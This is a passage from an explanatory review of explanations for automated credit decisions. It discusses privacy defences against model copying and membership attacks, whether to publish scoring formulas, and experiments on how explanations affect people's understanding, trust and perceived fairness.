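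Differential privacy usually makes a model less accurate because it adds noise during training. Oksuz and colleagues cite experiments on images in which it reduced membership attacks but could substantially damage both predictions and explanations. According to their survey, Pawelczyk and colleagues also noted that it may move decision boundaries and make recourse harder to act on. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) points out that one earlier finding in favour of differential privacy covered only counterfactuals for logistic regression. The guarantee doesn't protect our applicant's leaked letter, since the applicant's record was never in the training data. It doesn't prevent copying of the model either, because two counterfactuals reveal a noisy linear rule as easily as the original.

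Synthetic counterfactuals do not show a real customer's record, but Babaei and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which they still reveal who was in the training data. Ezzeddine and colleagues built differential privacy into the program that generates counterfactuals. Copying the model then worked only slightly better than it did without counterfactuals, and the explanations kept some of their usefulness.

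Lenders can also alter explanations before releasing them. *DeepLeak* (2026) clipped explanations of image models, masked them or added noise, which reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. But in another study in the survey, a small alteration changed the accuracy of copied models by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Adding a safety margin to the advice doesn't hide a linear rule. If the lender asked our applicant to reach 660 instead of 650, the two answers would be (57.5, 55) and (40, 20), which still give a slope of 2.

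The most relevant protection against leaked letters is ordinary security. A lender should guard a stored explanation as carefully as the application, by limiting who can see it and deleting it when it is no longer needed.

### Trade secrets and published rules

Milli and colleagues list three reasons for a company to keep its model secret: the model has competitive value, people may game it, and training data may leak. The first reason has some force, because a lender learns who repays partly by making loans that go bad, and a competitor that copies its model gets that knowledge without the losses.

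This objection is weakest for simple models. If a lender uses a linear formula and gives out exact counterfactuals, a competitor can already work out the approval rule from them. Keeping the formula secret then mainly hides it from ordinary applicants, who are less likely to do the calculation. Privacy is also a poor reason to hide a formula like the one in the loan example, because its few numbers summarise many borrowers and reveal very little about any one of them.

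Publishing the formula would let our applicant check the 625 and see that an error in the utilisation figure could change the decision. Dissanayake and Dutta mention that people could also judge their chances before sharing their data with a lender or making an application that might lower their credit score. But a published rule lets people check only that the lender applied it correctly. They would need evidence about past loans to find out whether it predicts repayment well.

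Publishing a complex model is riskier for the lender than publishing a simple one, and it helps applicants less because few could follow the calculation. Oksuz and colleagues describe a method by Zhong, Chen and Rudin that gives faithful explanations of individual decisions while revealing less about the decision boundary. The limited testing that Freiesleben and colleagues propose would also be enough to check a suspected error, and a competitor would need many applicants' results to build a good copy of the model.

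## What people understand from explanations and whether they judge decisions fairer

Applicants may not understand a lender's formula even if the lender publishes all of it. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people, but they have measured different outcomes, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Six outcomes and how researchers measure them

| Outcome | Example from the loan refusal | Usual measure |
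|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | The applicant thinks they know why the lender refused | Agreement with statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made" |
| Ability to predict the model | They can tell that an income of 45 and a utilisation of 45 would also lead to refusal | Accuracy of their guesses about new cases |
| Spotting an error | They notice that the file records their utilisation as 55 when it is 25 | Whether people reject or correct a wrong output |
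| Knowing what to do next | They know that a utilisation of 30 would be enough | Questions about changes to the case, or what people later do |
| Perceived fairness | They think the lender treated them properly | Ratings of the decision and the process |
| Appropriate trust | They accept a sound decision and question an unsound one | Reliance on correct outputs compared with reliance on wrong ones |

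Psychologists distinguish four kinds of perceived fairness. Distributive fairness is about the outcome, procedural fairness is about the process, informational fairness is about the explanation people receive, and interpersonal fairness is about how respectfully they are treated. An applicant could think that a lender explained its process well but that the process was unfair.

Questionnaires usually measure how much people trust a system, not whether it deserves their trust. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), which concerned loan applications, includes the item "I think I can trust the automated decision system." Someone who trusts a bad model completely would get the highest score on this item.

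A measure of behaviour can have the same limitation. One such measure is

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose a loan officer first gives our applicant a 55% chance of repaying, then sees the model's estimate of 25% and settles on 40%. The officer has moved 15 of the 30 percentage points towards the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. If the applicant's true utilisation is 25, the repayment rate for similar past borrowers is 55%, and the officer should have ignored the model. To find out whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to include cases where the model is wrong.

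### Simple models and mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) included such cases in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear model, which used either two or eight features and had either visible or hidden weights. The rest had no model.

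People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have made more accurate estimates if they had followed their model more closely.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this estimate than people who couldn't. The difference was small, about 0.2 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. It was about 0.3 when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower prices.

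This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model's, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. A lender could similarly ask staff for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and flag unusual applications.

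These participants used the model to judge something other than themselves, so they were more like loan officers than applicants. An applicant knows their own card use and may notice a wrong figure that a stranger would miss. The experiments are therefore not evidence against showing applicants their recorded data.

A model with visible weights can also be too long to follow. The eight-feature model with visible weights was the hardest for people to predict. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) asked 1,000 people to work out models' outputs and to predict how small changes to the input would affect them. It found evidence that people's accuracy fell as the number of arithmetic operations rose. The loan formula needs only three operations, so results for it would probably make the scorecards and trees that lenders use look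 easier to follow than they are.

### Counterfactual and causal explanations

Few researchers have checked whether people find counterfactual explanations natural, although researchers often recommend them for that reason. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review in which only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users.

Their own experiment had 127 participants and used an imaginary app that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the right answer after each. One group also got counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group got causal explanations ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a control group got only the right answer. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback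 or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about two more answers right in every 40 than the control group. Warren and colleagues report this effect as 0.22 standard deviations, but their means and standard deviations give nearly 0.6. Either way, guessing "over" or "under" at random would have got half the answers right, so nobody had learned the app's rule well.

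In the study, counterfactuals were not significantly better than causal explanations for prediction, but people rated them much higher, by 0.76 standard deviations for satisfaction and 0.88 for trust.

Whichever explanation they received, people got better with practice at judging how sex and a full or empty stomach affected the result, but not at judging the effects of alcohol units, weight or drinking time. Features with only two values may be easier to learn than features with many. Income and card utilisation can take many values, so a letter that gives a target ("30% or less") may teach an applicant what to aim for but not how the score works.

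### Styles of explanation and perceived justice

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied fairness with invented cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. All of the decisions went against the person. The explanations came in four styles:

- Influence: how strongly each feature counted for or against the person.
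- Sensitivity: what change would have reversed the decision.
- Case-based: a similar past customer and what happened to them.
- Demographic: outcome statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

Researchers interviewed 19 people, then ran two online experiments. In the larger one, each of 325 people saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation or none. Style had little effect. Ratings differed significantly between styles only on whether the process was fair (for loans only) and whether the decision used appropriate factors. Style accounted for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and about 6% in the second, as calculated from the test statistics.

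In the smaller experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers reject the same person, each with a different style of explanation. Style now affected most of the fairness ratings, though it accounted for only about 4% to 8% of the variation. People rated case-based explanations worst, and consistently below sensitivity explanations. An applicant with one refusal letter is in the same position as the people in the larger experiment and may not care much about the style of explanation, but someone who applies to several lenders can compare explanations.

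The interviews suggest why people dislike case-based explanations. One participant objected that a past employee's bad performance didn't mean the next would also do badly, because something else might have caused it. This is a fair criticism of an explanation that cites one person, and a lender could partly answer it by reporting that 15 of 20 similar borrowers defaulted. But some participants objected to judging anyone by statistics about others, which every model trained on past customers does, however its decisions are explained. People may therefore give case-based explanations low ratings because they understand how the decision was made and disapprove of it.

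People also judged a refusal more favourably if the explanation included what the applicant could change to be approved. One participant approved of refusing a man a loan because the explanation included how much more income, or how much smaller a loan, would have been enough, although such advice doesn't justify a refusal.

Across the online ratings, people who felt they understood the process also tended to call it fair, with a correlation of 0.40. Understanding may make a decision seem fairer, or people who approve of a decision may be more likely to believe they understand it.

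### More information, human oversight and appeals

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, studied how explanations affect informational fairness and the perceived trustworthiness of automated decisions. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reported that people judged the information fairer when they received more of it, but that the explanations also led them to question how the process was set up. For example, someone who learns exactly how a lender uses their postcode may reasonably appreciate the lender's openness and still object to the rule.

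The apartment experiments show that more information doesn't always help people notice mistakes. But a lender that wants high ratings for informational fairness has a reason to write a long letter, even if a short one would make an error in the file easier to see.

Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people descriptions of an imaginary loan process. They varied the stakes, with the loan being for either a home or a holiday, and whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest the decision. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness, and the right to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness. Higher ratings of both kinds were linked to higher ratings of overall fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the stakes affected either kind, but this doesn't show that they have no effect.

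In the study's exploratory analysis, people could still give low ratings to their say in the process and their influence on the outcome, even when they could appeal. Human oversight may also have made the process seem less consistent and more biased. This perception has some basis, because a loan officer who can make exceptions for personal circumstances can make them unevenly.

In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) criticises most earlier studies for treating explanations as ends in themselves. She thinks researchers should judge explanations in relation to people's right to contest decisions, and that explanations should also cover why an organisation built and adopted the system. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that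 the people they studied wanted help in making sense of a decision, support in contesting it and a clear account of who was responsible. Even an accurate list of feature attributions provides little of this.

### When an uninformative explanation raises trust

Suppose the lender writes to our applicant, "Our system compared your details with those of thousands of other customers and calculated your score." The sentence is true, but the lender could send it to every applicant, so it doesn't explain this refusal. It might still reassure the applicant. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from 2019 as showing that the presence of an explanation raises trust regardless of its quality. It also cites evidence that people find longer explanations more plausible and overestimate how well they understand.

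The alcohol experiment is consistent with this. The control group learned only that John was over the limit, yet on average they were slightly more satisfied than the people who were also told that the units he drank were the reason. That difference could be due to chance, but the extra information didn't clearly raise satisfaction.

Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with an app that recommended insulin doses. People who received rules contrasting the recommendation with an alternative said they understood the app better than people who received no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong, which is dangerous for someone with diabetes.

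The letter gives the applicant no good reason to trust the lender's model, because a lender with a bad model could send the same letter and reassure its applicants just as well. The applicant's trust may still be correct if the model happens to be good.

### When an accurate explanation lowers perceived fairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the four styles of explanation on a real model, a logistic regression that predicted reoffending from the COMPAS data. They used two versions of the model. Race had a weight of 0.177 in the first, which was trained on the original data, and −0.036 in the second, which was trained on data altered to reduce racial bias. Changing a defendant's race reversed the first version's prediction in 23 test cases, all close to the decision boundary.

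The 160 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, each saw one version of the model and one style of explanation, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. They rated the two predictions from cases where race could decide the outcome as less fair than the others, and they rated the original model as less fair than the altered one.

Sensitivity explanations showed most directly that a prediction depended on race, for example by stating that if a defendant called Nolan had been white, the model would have predicted no reoffending. They lowered the fairness ratings of such predictions, but only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the participants considered it fair or were neutral.

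The evidence for this pattern is not very strong. The expected interaction between style, version and type of case was far from significant until Dodge and colleagues took people's views on race into account, and the combined effect of all four was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). There is stronger evidence that ratings of affected and unaffected cases differed more with sensitivity explanations than with influence explanations (p = 0.02).

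Nolan's explanation was accurate, and the people who objected to it had learned something important about the model. They would have rated a vaguer explanation higher because they would not have learned this from it.

### Whether satisfaction can be the aim

Satisfying applicants can't be the main aim of an explanation. A lender with only that aim would send everyone the reassuring letter and withhold explanations like Nolan's. It could improve its ratings without improving any decision, and applicants would lose evidence they could use to challenge those decisions.

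Average perceived fairness fails for the same reason. The same fact about race lowered some people's ratings and not others', so the average also depends on the raters' values, which have no bearing on whether the model relied on race.

Dodge and colleagues' comparison suggests that helping people tell fair decisions from unfair ones is a better target than raising the average fairness rating. Suppose people give fair and unfair decisions the same average rating of 5.5 after one explanation, but give fair decisions 5.5 and unfair ones 3 after another. The first explanation produces a higher overall average if any of the decisions are unfair, but the second is more useful for telling them apart. To use this measure, researchers have to decide in advance which decisions are unfair, and people will dispute some of those choices. Clear faults, such as a wrong figure in the file or a prediction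 that changes with race, are a good place to start.

Satisfaction still has some value. Research on decisions made by humans shows that people care about fair treatment as well as the outcome, and an applicant may give up on a baffling or insulting letter. If two explanations are equally accurate and equally useful for finding errors or planning, the lender should send the one people prefer.

### Explanations in conversation

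In a conversation, unlike with a letter, our applicant could ask whether a $5,000 raise would help, learn that the score would be 635, and then ask about card use. They could also ask about the feature they suspect is wrong, instead of relying on the lender to mention it. Bove and colleagues propose conversational explanations partly because people normally explain things to each other in dialogue, but this is a design proposal rather than an experimental result.

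Conversation also gives the lender more ways to influence the applicant. People can form an opinion from the first thing they learn, and Bove and colleagues discuss choosing what users see first so that a bad first impression doesn't turn them away from a good system. A lender could use the same technique to calm someone who had good reason to complain. Chats can also run long, and length itself makes explanations more plausible.

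If a language model runs the conversation, it may state the wrong reasons, as some models did in the written explanations discussed earlier. The loan system, not the model, should therefore calculate any score the chat reports. To test whether a chat helps people find mistakes, researchers could plant an error in some participants' files and compare how many found it through a chat, a letter or a plain copy of their data. Asking people whether they enjoyed the chat would not measure this.

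### Imagined refusals and real ones

Most of these participants judged decisions about somebody else. Only 25% of the people in Binns and colleagues' larger experiment had ever applied for a loan. The decisions and explanations were invented, and participants could not appeal or ask for a human review. A real applicant has more reason to read closely and check the figures, but may also be angry or short of time. People's fairness ratings can depend on whether the outcome favours them, so onlookers' reactions may differ from those of refused applicants.

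Warren and colleagues' participants also had an unrealistic amount of practice. They studied 40 cases with answers before the final test, while a loan applicant may get one letter. If people learn this little from 40 examples, a single counterfactual probably teaches an applicant very little about the rest of the model, though it may still show them one useful change to make.

People's stated preferences may not predict their behavior. Binns and colleagues cite a study of news recommendations in which readers asked for explanations but did not open more articles when they received explanations.

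The field evidence cited here mostly concerns decisions made by humans. Researchers have long surveyed people who had been through such decisions. A 2001 meta-analysis of 45 studies in organisations and institutions found a correlation of 0.48 between how fair people judged the process (procedural justice) and the outcome (distributive justice), compared with 0.69 in the online experiments. So judgements about the process and the outcome are correlated in real life too, but this doesn't show what an explanation of a credit score would achieve.

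None of the experiments above followed refused applicants to see whether they corrected their records, appealed or later got a loan. Lenders could find out, because they already have to send reasons for refusals. They could send every refused applicant the required reasons and add either a counterfactual or a copy of the applicant's recorded data to some letters, chosen at random. They could then compare how many applicants in each group reported a genuine error, appealed successfully or qualified within a year, and whether those who qualified repaid.
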